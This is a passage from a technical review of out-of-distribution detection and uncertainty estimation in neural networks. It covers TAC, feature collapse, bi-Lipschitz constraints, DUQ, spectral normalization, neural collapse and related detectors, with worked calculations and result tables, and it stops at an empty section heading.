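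However, their suggested rule of declining whenever either score is too low can reduce V. The sorting model from the previous section accepts 850 messages and gets 810 right, so V is 0.65 at ω = 4. Suppose a second score leads the owner to decline 50 of those 850 messages, and that 45 of the 50 answers would have been right. The owner loses 45 right answers and avoids 5 wrong ones, so V changes by (−45 + 4 × 5)/1,000 and falls to 0.625. The second score was informative, because the declined answers were less accurate (90%) than the rest (about 95.6%). But declining them was a mistake, because at this ω an answer is worth giving whenever it is right more than 80% of the time.

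An owner can avoid such losses by setting both thresholds on labelled data, but must then fit two numbers instead of one, and thresholds fitted to a small sample may fail later. The paper reports results for each score separately but not for the two combined, so the size of any gain from combining them is unknown.

TAC measures the distance from the profile to the nearest code, which may belong to a different class from the one the frozen classifier chose. In the toy case, if the frozen classifier answered B for the first input, the distance of 1.1 to A would look reassuring even though the distance to B was 5.3. A sensible monitor would measure the distance to the code for the classifier's answer, or raise a flag whenever the class with the nearest code differs from that answer. Monteiro and colleagues propose the second option in their later article.

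The distance is also not a probability. A distance of 30 might mean that 95% of answers are right in one application and 60% in another. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports an expected calibration error, a Brier score or any other measure of calibration. This is easy to miss because *Constraining Low-level Representations to Define Effective Confidence Scores*, an earlier workshop version by Monteiro, Rodriguez and colleagues, refers to "accurate confidence levels", and ServiceNow, the company where the work was done, lists the later paper on a web page titled *Calibration*. The results concern ranking, so deciding whether an answer clears the 80% limit would first require labelled data to measure how often answers at each distance are right.

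### What has followed

No other group appears to have published a test or an extension of TAC by October 2026. ServiceNow's public code, *Total Activation Classifiers*, covers a subset of the models and has launch options only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so checking the text or ImageNet results would require rebuilding part of the set-up. In their article for a general audience, Monteiro and colleagues say they planned to explore two extensions. One is to treat each layer as a separate predictor and combine the layers as an ensemble. The other is to learn the codes from data, so that two breeds of dog have more similar codes than a dog and an aeroplane.

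TAC requires two breeds of dog to produce patterns as different as those of any other pair of classes, even though their images share most features. Learned codes would address this, but they would also bring similar classes closer together and so make some confusions easier. *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a more distantly related method that already learns its reference points. It trains a network together with a codebook that stores a compressed version of the training inputs, and uses a new input's distance from the codebook as its uncertainty. The paper reports better detection of errors and unfamiliar inputs than several earlier methods, including ensembles. These results are not evidence about TAC itself, because the codebook entries summarise training inputs and are not random labels for classes, but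 they do suggest that measuring distance from stored patterns is workable.

With fixed codes, TAC can detect an unfamiliar input only if its activation profile is far from every class's code. A network trained on dogs but not wolves may respond to a wolf's ears, muzzle and fur as it would to a dog's, and reproduce the whole dog code. Neither of TAC's losses penalises this, because both apply only to training inputs and their labels. The distance will therefore flag the wolf only if the layers before the sums already separate it from the dogs. If the network responded to unfamiliar inputs at random instead, TAC would catch nearly all of them, because a random string of 48 bits has only about one chance in 60,000 of lying within 8 positions of any of ten random codes.

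## Keeping different inputs apart in the network's representations

If the network represents the wolf exactly like a dog, no other score computed from that representation can tell the two apart either. If two inputs x and x′ have the same representation, so that h(x) = h(x′), then s(h(x)) = s(h(x′)) for every function s, whether s is a distance, a density or a second neural network. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this problem feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. The remedy has to act on the layers that compute h.

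Suppose collapse gives 40% of the unfamiliar inputs representations distributed exactly like those of familiar inputs. On that 40%, every score performs at chance. Even a score that ranks all the other inputs perfectly has an AUROC of at most 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%, and no temperature, threshold or extra calibration data will raise that limit. If the collapse is only partial, a very sensitive score could in principle amplify the small remaining differences. But it would also amplify small differences among familiar inputs, and without unfamiliar examples there is no way to know which differences matter.

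### Why training discards the information

Van Amersfoort and colleagues explain the cause with a problem that has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from an occasional random flip. The best classifier uses only x₁, so a network can drop x₂ in its first layer without losing accuracy. It then treats the input (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), even though (1, 1000) is far outside the training data.

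Whether the network should flag an abnormal value of x₂ depends on what x₂ measures. The value is presumably important if these are medical measurements, but the network is right to ignore it if x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. The training data are the same in both cases, so the right response cannot be determined from them. Any constraint that makes a network keep x₂ therefore relies on an assumption about which differences are worth keeping. It may also reduce accuracy, because the network has to represent changes that do not help it classify.

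Ordinary training drops irrelevant inputs, and Liu and colleagues argue that late in training it also enlarges the network's logits by stretching its representations enormously along the few directions that separate the classes. All other directions become small by comparison, so an unfamiliar input that differs from familiar ones only along those directions hardly stands out.

### What to predict where nothing is known

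The case for preserving distances starts from the formula in the first section that mixes the learned prediction with equal probabilities for all classes. Liu and colleagues derive it by treating prediction as a game in which the model outputs its probabilities and an opponent then picks the true labels of all unfamiliar inputs to maximize the loss.

For the Brier score, the solution takes only a few lines. Suppose a model gives probabilities p₁, …, p_K to an input about which it knows nothing. If the true class turns out to be k, the loss is

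Σ_j p_j² − 2p_k + 1

Nature picks the class with the smallest p_k. That smallest probability is at most 1/K, and the sum of the squares is at least 1/K, so the worst-case loss is at least

1/K − 2/K + 1 = 1 − 1/K

and only equal probabilities reach this minimum. With ten classes it is 0.90. A model that gives 0.99 to one class and divides the rest evenly risks a loss of 1.98. Under the log loss the same two models risk 2.3 and 6.8. Liu and colleagues prove the result for a wider family of proper scoring rules that includes both.

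In a footnote, Liu and colleagues state the two assumptions behind their proof: nature is adversarial, and the classes are all equally unlike one another, so that the truth can always be as far as possible from the prediction. In their example, a patient unlike those a cancer model was trained on has a different type of cancer, which needs a completely different treatment. The pickup truck from the first section violates the second assumption, and ordinary image damage violates the first. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a plain network still classified 79% of artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly. Assigning equal probabilities to every damaged image would have discarded that information. The uniform prediction is therefore best read as the limit that a model should approach gradually as inputs get farther from its training data.

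Liu and colleagues infer that a model must represent well how far an input is from the training data in order to detect whether the input is familiar. They call a model distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty, such as the entropy of its prediction, rises steadily with that distance. The inference is plausible but informal. An input from a new class can be close to the training data, and a rare but legitimate kind of input can be far from most of the training data.

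Their formal definition also does not quite capture the idea, because it uses the average distance to all training inputs. In the fish example from the first section, there are equal numbers of small fish near −1 and large fish near +1. The average distance from x = 1, in the middle of the large fish, is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. It is also 1 from x = 0, where there are no fish. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, uses the average squared distance instead, which makes the empty middle look closer to the data (1) than either cluster (2). The distance to the nearest training inputs would be a better definition. It is also closer to what their method does in practice, since the uncertainty of its output layer, a Gaussian process, depends mostly on nearby training examples.

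The output layer of a distance-aware network must respond to distance in the representation, which a standard linear layer does not do. Distance in the representation must also correspond to distance between inputs. Liu and colleagues recommend the usual measure, distance from the boundary between classes, for finding ambiguous cases when all inputs come from the training distribution. They recommend distance from the data when the distribution may shift and errors are dangerous.

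### Limits on stretching and shrinking

The requirement on the representation is a bi-Lipschitz constraint. For a distance d between inputs, there must be positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that every pair of inputs x and x′ satisfies

L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

The upper limit stops a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in the representation. The lower limit rules out feature collapse. The upper limit alone can't do this, because a network that maps every input to the same point still satisfies it.

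Detection depends on the ratio L₂/L₁. Suppose one input is 5 units from a training example and another is 1 unit away. The constraint guarantees that the first stays further away in the representation only if 5L₁ > L₂, meaning the ratio is below 5. Multiplying all representations by a constant scales L₁ and L₂ by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

Many modern networks have a structure that makes such limits easy to derive. A residual block computes x + g(x), so it passes its input on unchanged and adds a learned correction g(x). Suppose g stretches distances by at most a factor α:

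‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ α‖x − x′‖

The difference between the block's two outputs is (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′)). The second part can lengthen the first by at most α‖x − x′‖, when both point the same way, and can shorten it by at most the same amount, when they point in opposite directions. So

(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖

Each block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, so n blocks in a row multiply them by a factor between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. The table gives these limits for ten blocks.

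| α | Smallest factor | Largest factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |

The guarantee is meaningful at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.9 a distance of 1 may shrink to a ten-billionth, which no score could distinguish from collapse. Liu and colleagues state the result for α up to and including 1, but at α = 1 the lower limit is zero. The condition then allows the correction g(x) = −x, which makes the block map every input to zero.

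These are worst cases. Distances are multiplied by the smallest factor only if every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can, which may not happen in a trained network. A network with α = 0.9 can therefore preserve distances quite well, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

The derivation also assumes that the representation has as many dimensions as the input. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, while the last representation of the WideResNet in Liu and colleagues' experiments has 640. Any continuous function from 3,072 dimensions to 640 maps some different inputs to the same point, so a positive lower limit is possible only on a smaller set of inputs, such as the images that occur in practice. Liu and colleagues accept this, and add that strict preservation would probably be undesirable anyway, because a very small α forces each block towards copying its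 input and leaves the network little freedom to learn. They aim for approximate preservation, citing a frequency analysis by Smith, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), which concluded that under mild assumptions residual networks approximately preserve distances in the low-frequency part of an image, meaning its coarse structure.

### Penalising the gradient

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to enforce sensitivity through the training loss. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces softmax with a comparison between the representation and one learned centre e_c per class:

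K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

W_c is a learned matrix for class c, n is the length of e_c, and σ sets how quickly K_c falls with distance. K_c is 1 at the centre and approaches 0 far away. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as its confidence. During training, each centre is a running average of its class's examples.

To prevent collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues add a gradient penalty to the classification loss:

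λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the sum of the K_c changes as each number in the input changes. For each batch of training examples, the computer runs the network forwards to get the K_c, then backwards to the input to get the gradient. It adds the penalty to the loss and runs backwards again, this time also through the gradient calculation, to work out how to adjust the weights.

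The penalty is two-sided. It is zero when the gradient has length 1, rises to 9λ when the length is 2, and is λ when the length is 0. A one-sided version, λ max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1), would be 3λ at length 2 and zero at length 0, so it would not penalize a network that is insensitive to its input. Earlier researchers had mostly used gradient penalties to make networks smoother, but van Amersfoort and colleagues stress that they also want to keep the gradient from becoming too small.

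This does not mathematically guarantee a lower limit on distances. The sum of the K_c is a single number, so at each training image its gradient points in only one direction in the 3,072-dimensional input space. To a first approximation, the network can be insensitive to changes in every direction perpendicular to that gradient without incurring a penalty. The penalty also applies only at the training examples. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that collapse still seems mathematically possible, and they call their explanation "speculative".

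Part of the explanation may lie in the formula for K_c, which reaches its maximum at a class centre and so has zero gradient there. If the network mapped every training image of a class exactly onto the centre, each image would incur a penalty of about λ. The two-sided penalty therefore discourages the most complete form of collapse, but it leaves many partial forms unpenalised.

The more obvious target would be the representation h, but h has many components, and computing all their gradients takes a lot of computation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues estimated the gradients from random projections, which worked on a toy problem but gave inconsistent results on larger data. They also tried invertible networks, which by design cannot map different inputs to the same representation. These networks also did well on the toy problem, but on images they needed an unreasonable amount of memory, and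 the researchers could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty from them. They concluded that reducing the number of dimensions is an important reason image classifiers work, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that strict preservation is undesirable.

The penalty slows training. On the graphics card that van Amersfoort and colleagues used, one training pass through CIFAR-10 took 21 seconds for a softmax network, 27 seconds for DUQ without the penalty and 103 seconds with it. Five softmax networks take 105 seconds, so training DUQ with the penalty takes about as long as training an ensemble of five. Once trained, DUQ is about four times as fast as the ensemble and 25% slower than a single softmax network. With λ = 0.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 93.2%, while the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 86.1% to 92.7%.

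Choosing λ is awkward for the same reason that x₂ was awkward in the toy problem. Accuracy on familiar data usually favours a small λ, and the unfamiliar inputs the network will meet later are not available for tuning. In one experiment, van Amersfoort and colleagues used a third dataset to choose λ. For CIFAR-10, they chose the λ at which the network's confidence score best separated right from wrong answers on held-out familiar images. They found that this choice also worked well for unfamiliar images, but, as the first section explained, one can't count on that.

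Training was harder on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a 50-layer network at first failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty, which it replaces with spectral normalization, though the other settings still had to be chosen carefully. Liu and colleagues also found that the two-sided penalty could make deep residual networks unstable and restricted them too much on CIFAR-100.

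In the 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues also objected on theoretical grounds that forcing a residual block x + g(x) to have a gradient of length 1 can push g towards zero, so that the block merely copies its input. The objection applies only indirectly to DUQ, because DUQ's penalty applies to the output of the whole network, not to each block.

One can also build the limits into the network instead of using a penalty. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) does this for DUQ, replacing the layers that compute h with a network that is bi-Lipschitz whatever its weights.

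### Rescaling the weights

Spectral normalization limits α more directly, by controlling the weights inside g. In the simplest case, g multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies a function such as ReLU. Adding a constant does not change distances, and ReLU never increases them, so g can stretch a distance by at most the largest factor by which W can stretch one. This factor is W's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm.

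Calculating this value exactly for every layer after every training step would be slow, so Liu and colleagues use power iteration:

1. Take a vector v of length 1.
2. Multiply v by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescale the result to length 1. This turns v towards the direction that W stretches most.
3. Use m = ‖Wv‖ as the estimate of the largest singular value.
4. If m exceeds a chosen limit c, replace W by (c/m)W. Otherwise leave W as it is.

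Suppose W has singular values of 3 and 1, and v starts halfway between the two corresponding directions. The estimate is 2.24 before the first iteration, 2.98 after one and 3.00 after two. With c = 1, the computer divides W by 3, and the singular values become 1 and 1/3. With c = 6, it leaves W unchanged. Liu and colleagues find one iteration per training step sufficient, which is reasonable because implementations normally keep v from one step to the next and the weights change only a little in between.

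Normalization sets only the upper limit on g. The lower limit on the whole block comes from the residual connection, which passes x on unchanged. Without that connection, a matrix with singular values of 1 and 0 would satisfy a limit of c = 1 and still erase one direction. Normalizing the weights of layers without residual connections therefore does not prevent collapse. *probly* (2026), a software library that implements both DUQ and methods based on spectral normalization, describes the representation as "approximately bi-Lipschitz" only when normalization is combined with residual connections.

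The limits in published experiments are much looser than the theorem requires. For the WideResNet, Liu and colleagues set c = 6. A block with α = 6 has a lower limit of 1 − 6 = −5, which adds no constraint because distances are never negative. In that network, g contains two convolutional layers, so the limit would permit a factor of 36 before counting other components. The normalization also leaves any matrix with an estimated spectral norm below 6 unchanged.

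Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the large value of c. Their technique does not precisely control the true spectral norm of a convolution. Dropout and batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, can also change how much a layer stretches distances. A smaller c hurt accuracy. They recommend trying values such as 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 2 and keeping the smallest one at which the network predicts as well as before.

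The recommended c for the fully connected layers of a transformer, the design behind most language models, is between 0.95 and 1. Even this gives almost no guarantee in a deep network. If α is 0.95 in each of twelve blocks, the lower bound on how much the network scales distances is (1 − 0.95)¹², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Attention layers, which mix information between words, also lack the simple form that the derivation assumes. So the theorem explains why limiting the weights of a residual network might help, but it does not guarantee that the networks in the experiments preserve distances, which has to be tested empirically.

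Spectral normalization at least requires little extra computation. Training needs a few more matrix multiplications per step and no second pass through the gradients. In the 2020 paper, a plain WideResNet took 3.91 milliseconds to classify a CIFAR-10 image. The same network took 5.20 milliseconds with normalization and 6.25 milliseconds with both normalization and a Gaussian process layer, while an ensemble of ten took 38.10 milliseconds. Storing the rescaled weights after training should eliminate the extra time for normalization, since the weights no longer change.

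### Two moons

The two-moons problem illustrates both methods most clearly. Its data are points in a plane, where each class forms a crescent and the two crescents interlock. A good model should be confident on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else.

Liu and colleagues trained four versions of a residual network on this problem, with and without each of their two components. They left a third cluster of points out of training and used it as the unfamiliar class.

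| Network | Representation | Confidence away from the crescents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Familiar and unfamiliar points close together | High |
| Spectral normalization only | Better separated | Still high |
| Gaussian process layer only | Familiar and unfamiliar points close together | Still high, especially near the unfamiliar class |
| Both | Better separated | Low |

This follows from the argument. Normalization keeps the information in the representation, but a linear output layer does not use it. The Gaussian process layer responds to distance, but without normalization the distances it receives are misleading. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did not solve the problem either, since in a related experiment with a twelve-layer network both were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes.

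Van Amersfoort and colleagues ran the corresponding test for DUQ with 1,000 points and a network with three layers of 20 units. Without the gradient penalty, the network was confident in regions far from the data. The one-sided penalty did not help, and areas of high confidence still extended beyond the crescents. With the two-sided penalty, confidence was high on the crescents and low elsewhere, including the space between them. Their ensemble was uncertain only along a diagonal line, because the problem is so simple that all its members learned nearly the same solution.

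Both comparisons consist of coloured maps without error measures. Liu and colleagues' pictures of the representations also come from t-SNE, which projects many dimensions onto two and distorts distances. More importantly, two moons is an unusually favourable case. The network does not have to reduce the number of dimensions, and ordinary distance in the plane is the distance one wants to preserve, whereas neither holds for photographs or sentences.

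### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

A constraint that preserves distances between pixels or words may not preserve the differences that matter. Shifting a photograph of a fence sideways by a few pixels can change almost every number in the file, even though it still shows the same fence. Adding the word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but changes only one word.

Liu and colleagues (2020) argued that a bi-Lipschitz network usually preserves meaningful distances. The upper limit makes the network less sensitive to meaningless changes, such as pixel noise, and the lower limit keeps it from ignoring meaningful ones. This holds only if d, the distance between inputs, already measures differences in meaning. Spectral normalization limits how far a layer stretches or shrinks the vectors it receives, and the same limits apply to a change of meaning and a change of lighting if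 the two are equally large as vectors.

The later paper's more careful answer uses the ratio ρ of the distance in meaning to the surface distance for a given pair of inputs. This ratio is large for the two sentences that differ by "not" and small for the two photographs of the fence. If the network preserves surface distances within the limits L₁ and L₂, it also preserves that pair's distance in meaning within the limits L₁/ρ and L₂/ρ. As long as ρ is neither zero nor infinite, the lower limit stays above zero, so a difference in meaning cannot disappear completely.

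The guarantee looks much weaker in a numerical example. Suppose the limits are 0.35 and 2.6, as for ten blocks at α = 0.1, and ρ is 10 for the sentences and 0.1 for the photographs. (A single network would not process both, but the same contrast occurs within each kind of data.) For each unit of difference in meaning, the sentences end up between 0.035 and 0.26 apart and the photographs between 3.5 and 26. The trivial change therefore moves the representation at least 13 times as far, per unit of meaning, as the important one. A tight constraint on surface distance forces this imbalance. If the two photographs mean exactly the same thing, ρ is zero and there is no upper limit in terms of meaning, but the lower limit on surface distance still forces the network to keep them apart.

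This is another reason, besides the loss of accuracy, to prefer a loose constraint. When people know in advance which differences are irrelevant, it also helps to build that knowledge into the network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use convolutional networks because these are designed to respond the same way to an object wherever it appears in the picture. A network that completely ignores position violates the lower limit for every pair of images that differ only by a shift, but for most purposes ignoring position is desirable.

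Liu and colleagues also point to methods that teach meaningful distances directly. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of an image, such as rotated ones, under the same label. Contrastive learning trains it to place similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Pretraining on a large collection of text or images gives it a measure of similarity to start from. These methods can give better distances near the examples they cover, but they need extra data or expert knowledge. Spectral normalization needs neither and applies to all inputs, but its limit is looser and is the same in every direction. Liu and colleagues found that it could still be useful on images and text, which they describe as perhaps surprising, and they present their account of distances in meaning as a starting point for further work.

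## How tightly each class should be clustered

A network that preserves distances has to give photographs of two different dogs distinct representations. Ordinary training makes those representations more alike, because the loss is lowest when both photographs get the same confident answer, and the simplest way to achieve that is to represent them almost identically. TAC has a similar effect, since the representation of every dog has to match the same class code. Researchers disagree about whether this tight clustering makes unfamiliar inputs easier or harder to detect, and the answer seems to depend on the kind of input.

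### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described the end point of this process in 2020 and called it neural collapse. When training continues long after a network classifies all its training examples correctly, four things happen in the last representation and the output layer:

1. The training examples of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between them that are as large as possible.
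3. The output layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. The network in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest.

A short calculation gives the largest possible angle. Let u_1, …, u_K be the class means, measured from their common centre and rescaled to length 1. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative:

0 ≤ ‖u_1 + … + u_K‖² = K + Σ_{j≠k} u_j · u_k

The last sum has K(K − 1) terms, each the cosine of the angle between two means, so the average cosine is at least −1/(K − 1). Under neural collapse, every pair of means has this minimum cosine, so the angle between them is 120° for three classes, 96.4° for ten and 90.6° for a hundred. These means span only K − 1 dimensions, while the representation may have 512 or 2,048, so a fully collapsed network leaves most directions unused on its training data.

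The usual measure of within-class shrinkage is

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / K

where Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † marks the pseudoinverse, a matrix inverse that skips directions without variance. If two classes have means at −1 and +1 and a variance of 0.5 around them, NC1 is 0.25. Halving the standard deviation within each class lowers it to 0.0625, and doubling every representation leaves it unchanged. Complete collapse takes very long training, but *MahaVar* (2026), which builds a detector on this geometry, notes that the same trends appear much earlier. They also tend to be stronger on the training set than on new data.

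Neural collapse differs from feature collapse, which merges familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. A network trained on dogs but not wolves could map all its training dogs to one point and wolves to another, which avoids feature collapse. It could also spread the dogs widely and scatter wolves among them, which is feature collapse without neural collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025), however, uses "feature collapse" for the first of the four properties of neural collapse above. Complete neural collapse is incompatible with the bi-Lipschitz constraints used to prevent feature collapse, because it puts different dogs at the same point, which violates their lower limit.

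### When tighter clusters help

Suppose familiar dogs and unfamiliar animals are each normally distributed along one direction in the representation, with the same standard deviation s and means a distance δ apart. If the score is the position along this direction, the AUROC is Φ(δ / (s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Effect of tighter clustering | s | δ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
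| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| Only the spread of each group shrinks | 0.5 | 1 | 92% |
| The spread and the shift shrink equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 76% |
| The shift shrinks more than the spread | 0.5 | 0.25 | 64% |

Supporters of compact classes expect the result in the second row, where unfamiliar inputs fall between the clusters. Critics expect the result in the last row, because a network that learns to ignore differences among dogs may also learn to ignore whatever distinguishes a dog from a wolf. Training fixes s on the familiar data, but nothing in the loss controls δ, so only experiments can show which row applies.

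### Normalizing the representation

The best-known evidence for compactness comes from Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They added one line of code, which rescales each representation z to length 1 during training:

z_norm = z / max(‖z‖, ε)

The small constant ε only prevents division by zero. All representations now lie on a sphere, so the network can't lower its loss by lengthening them and has to separate the classes by angle alone. This speeds up every aspect of neural collapse. After 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, NC1 was 0.17 with normalization and 2.69 without.

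Haas and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class's representations and treated inputs in low-density regions as unfamiliar. Their networks also used spectral normalization. The table gives averages over 15 runs of an 18-layer residual network, with AUROC for three sources of unfamiliar images.

| Training | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
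| 350 epochs, not normalized | 91.5% | 87.5% | 89.4% | 93.5% |
| 60 epochs, not normalized | 91.2% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 89.8% |
| 60 epochs, normalized | 93.8% | 88.1% | 90.4% | 92.7% |

Normalization also made the results more consistent. With it, the worst run on house numbers scored 92.4% after 60 epochs, while the worst of the long runs without it scored 87.7%. With a 50-layer network, normalization slightly lowered the average on house numbers, from 95.5% to 94.5%, but raised it on CIFAR-100, from 87.1% to 89.4%.

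These comparisons don't show that collapse caused the gain, because at 60 epochs the normalized networks were also more accurate. Haas and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test, in which they took 15 ordinary networks after 50 epochs and continued training them in two ways, either with cross-entropy or with a loss that consisted only of measures of neural collapse. After two more epochs, AUROC had risen by 3.8 points in the collapse group and by 0.8 in the cross-entropy group, whose average gain never exceeded 1.7. But after about five epochs, AUROC had peaked and was falling in nearly all the networks in the collapse group. No measure of collapse correlated directly with AUROC in this experiment, so the paper supports inducing some collapse early but gives no reason to maximise it. Later papers sometimes cite it for stronger claims, both for and against collapse.

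### Using the unused directions

NECO, a detector from the 2024 ICLR conference, leaves training alone and uses the geometry to score inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, summarise its score as the relative length of a representation inside the main directions of the familiar data. In symbols,

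score = ‖P h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

where P projects onto those directions. A familiar input with a component of length 4.9 inside them and 1 outside scores 0.98. An unfamiliar one with components of 3 and 4 scores 0.6. The more completely the familiar data have collapsed into K − 1 dimensions, the more clearly anything outside those dimensions stands out. The score fails on unfamiliar inputs whose representations lie within the same dimensions.

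Several detectors have since used the same geometry. *BootOOD* (2025) objects that many of them rely on the strong assumption that familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ in angle. It also cites evidence that the length of the representation carries information about unfamiliar inputs. A score computed only after Haas and colleagues' normalization cannot use that length.

### An experiment with CenterLoss

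CenterLoss is a more forceful way to make classes compact. It adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the squared distance between a representation and the centre of its class:

α ‖z − c_y‖²

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss (α = 0.01). CenterLoss raised the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5, and accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4%. But the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs fell from 0.9483 to 0.9366.

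This is a single-author study on one small dataset, and each figure comes from a single run. Ray repeated the version with CenterLoss using five random seeds and got averages between 0.9209 and 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The gap of 0.0117 is not much larger than that, and Ray did not repeat the version without CenterLoss. The test also favours kinds of input used in training. Ray trained the calibration head, a small network that turns three statistics into the final score, to recognise noise and 5,000 images of house numbers, and two of the three test sources were noise and other house numbers.

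The third source, 50 classes from CIFAR-100, was not used to train the head. AUROC on this source was 0.8955 with CenterLoss and 0.9079 without it, a gap about three times the seed-to-seed standard deviation of 0.0039. The effect may be real, but a single run without CenterLoss can't establish it. Ray suggests that very tight clusters distort the covariance used to compute the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the familiar data vary in each direction.

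Ray's result is compatible with Haas and colleagues' if detection works best when classes are moderately compact. Even without CenterLoss, Ray's version undergoes some neural collapse because it trains with label smoothing, which sets the target for the right class slightly below 1. Harun and colleagues report that label smoothing strengthens collapse.

### Training data from a single domain

A more basic objection concerns training sets in which all images look alike, such as microscope pictures of colon tissue. The features that mark an image as a tissue slide are the same in every class, so they do not help to tell the classes apart. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that training must therefore discard them. They divide an input into class features x_y and domain features x_d, independent of each other, and consider a representation z that minimises

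I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

I denotes mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and y is the class. Any information in z about x_d raises the first term without improving the prediction of y. They conclude that the best representation that still predicts the class perfectly well has I(x_d; z) = 0.

The theorem describes ideal compression, which real training may not reach. Even ideal compression would not determine how the network responds to its first chest X-ray, because mutual information is an average over the training distribution, where the domain never changes. A network might ignore every variation among tissue slides and still produce an unusual representation for an X-ray. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the loss of information from poor detection rather than measuring it directly.

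Yang and colleagues' experiments do show that single-domain training can cause serious problems. They report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A score that does no better than chance accepts 95% of unfamiliar inputs too. The table below gives results for images from other domains, including handwritten digits, textures and chest X-rays. The first two scores come from a 50-layer network fine-tuned on each dataset. The last uses distances to the nearest training images in DINOv2, a general image model that they left unchanged.

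| Training data | Effective rank per class | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, frozen DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | about 1 | 53.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Satellite images | about 1 | 49.8% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Food | about 1 | 63.7% | 52.1% | 0.6% |
| Kidney tissue | about 1 | 76.6% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Waste | about 13 | 42.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Rocks | about 62 | 71.8% | 44.2% | 6.6% |

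For kidney tissue, softmax misses three quarters of the images from other domains, while a Mahalanobis distance from the same trained network misses under 4%. Most of the information was therefore still in the network, but the softmax score did not use it. On food, both scores do badly, even though DINOv2 separates the images easily. Detectors designed around neural collapse do not solve the problem. One of them, NCI, had an average FPR95 of 36.1% across ten such datasets, compared with 16.2% for the Mahalanobis distance.

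The second column comes from a follow-up by Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, which offers a way to measure how far a representation has collapsed. Let λ̂_i be the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction. The effective rank is

r_eff = exp(−Σ_i λ̂_i log λ̂_i)

If eight directions share the variance equally, it is 8. If one direction has 90% and another 10%, it is about 1.4. An effective rank close to the number of classes means that the representation encodes little except the class. The 2026 paper blames this compression for the failures, but the table shows that rank alone does not predict them. Four datasets have a rank of about 1 per class, and their FPR95 with the Mahalanobis distance ranges from 3.8% to 52.1%. Rocks have by far the highest rank and the second-worst result. (The two papers may not have trained their networks identically.)

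The follow-up also found that the signal marking unfamiliar inputs often survives. In 38 of 40 experiments with ordinary training, the representations of unfamiliar inputs had more of their length outside the main class directions than those of familiar inputs did, which is the kind of difference NECO measures. Yang and colleagues argue that because this difference is small in absolute terms, the class directions dominate ordinary distances. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, another paper from 2026, likewise attributes a failure to detect simple geometric structures to the concentration of variance.

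### What the training target leaves out

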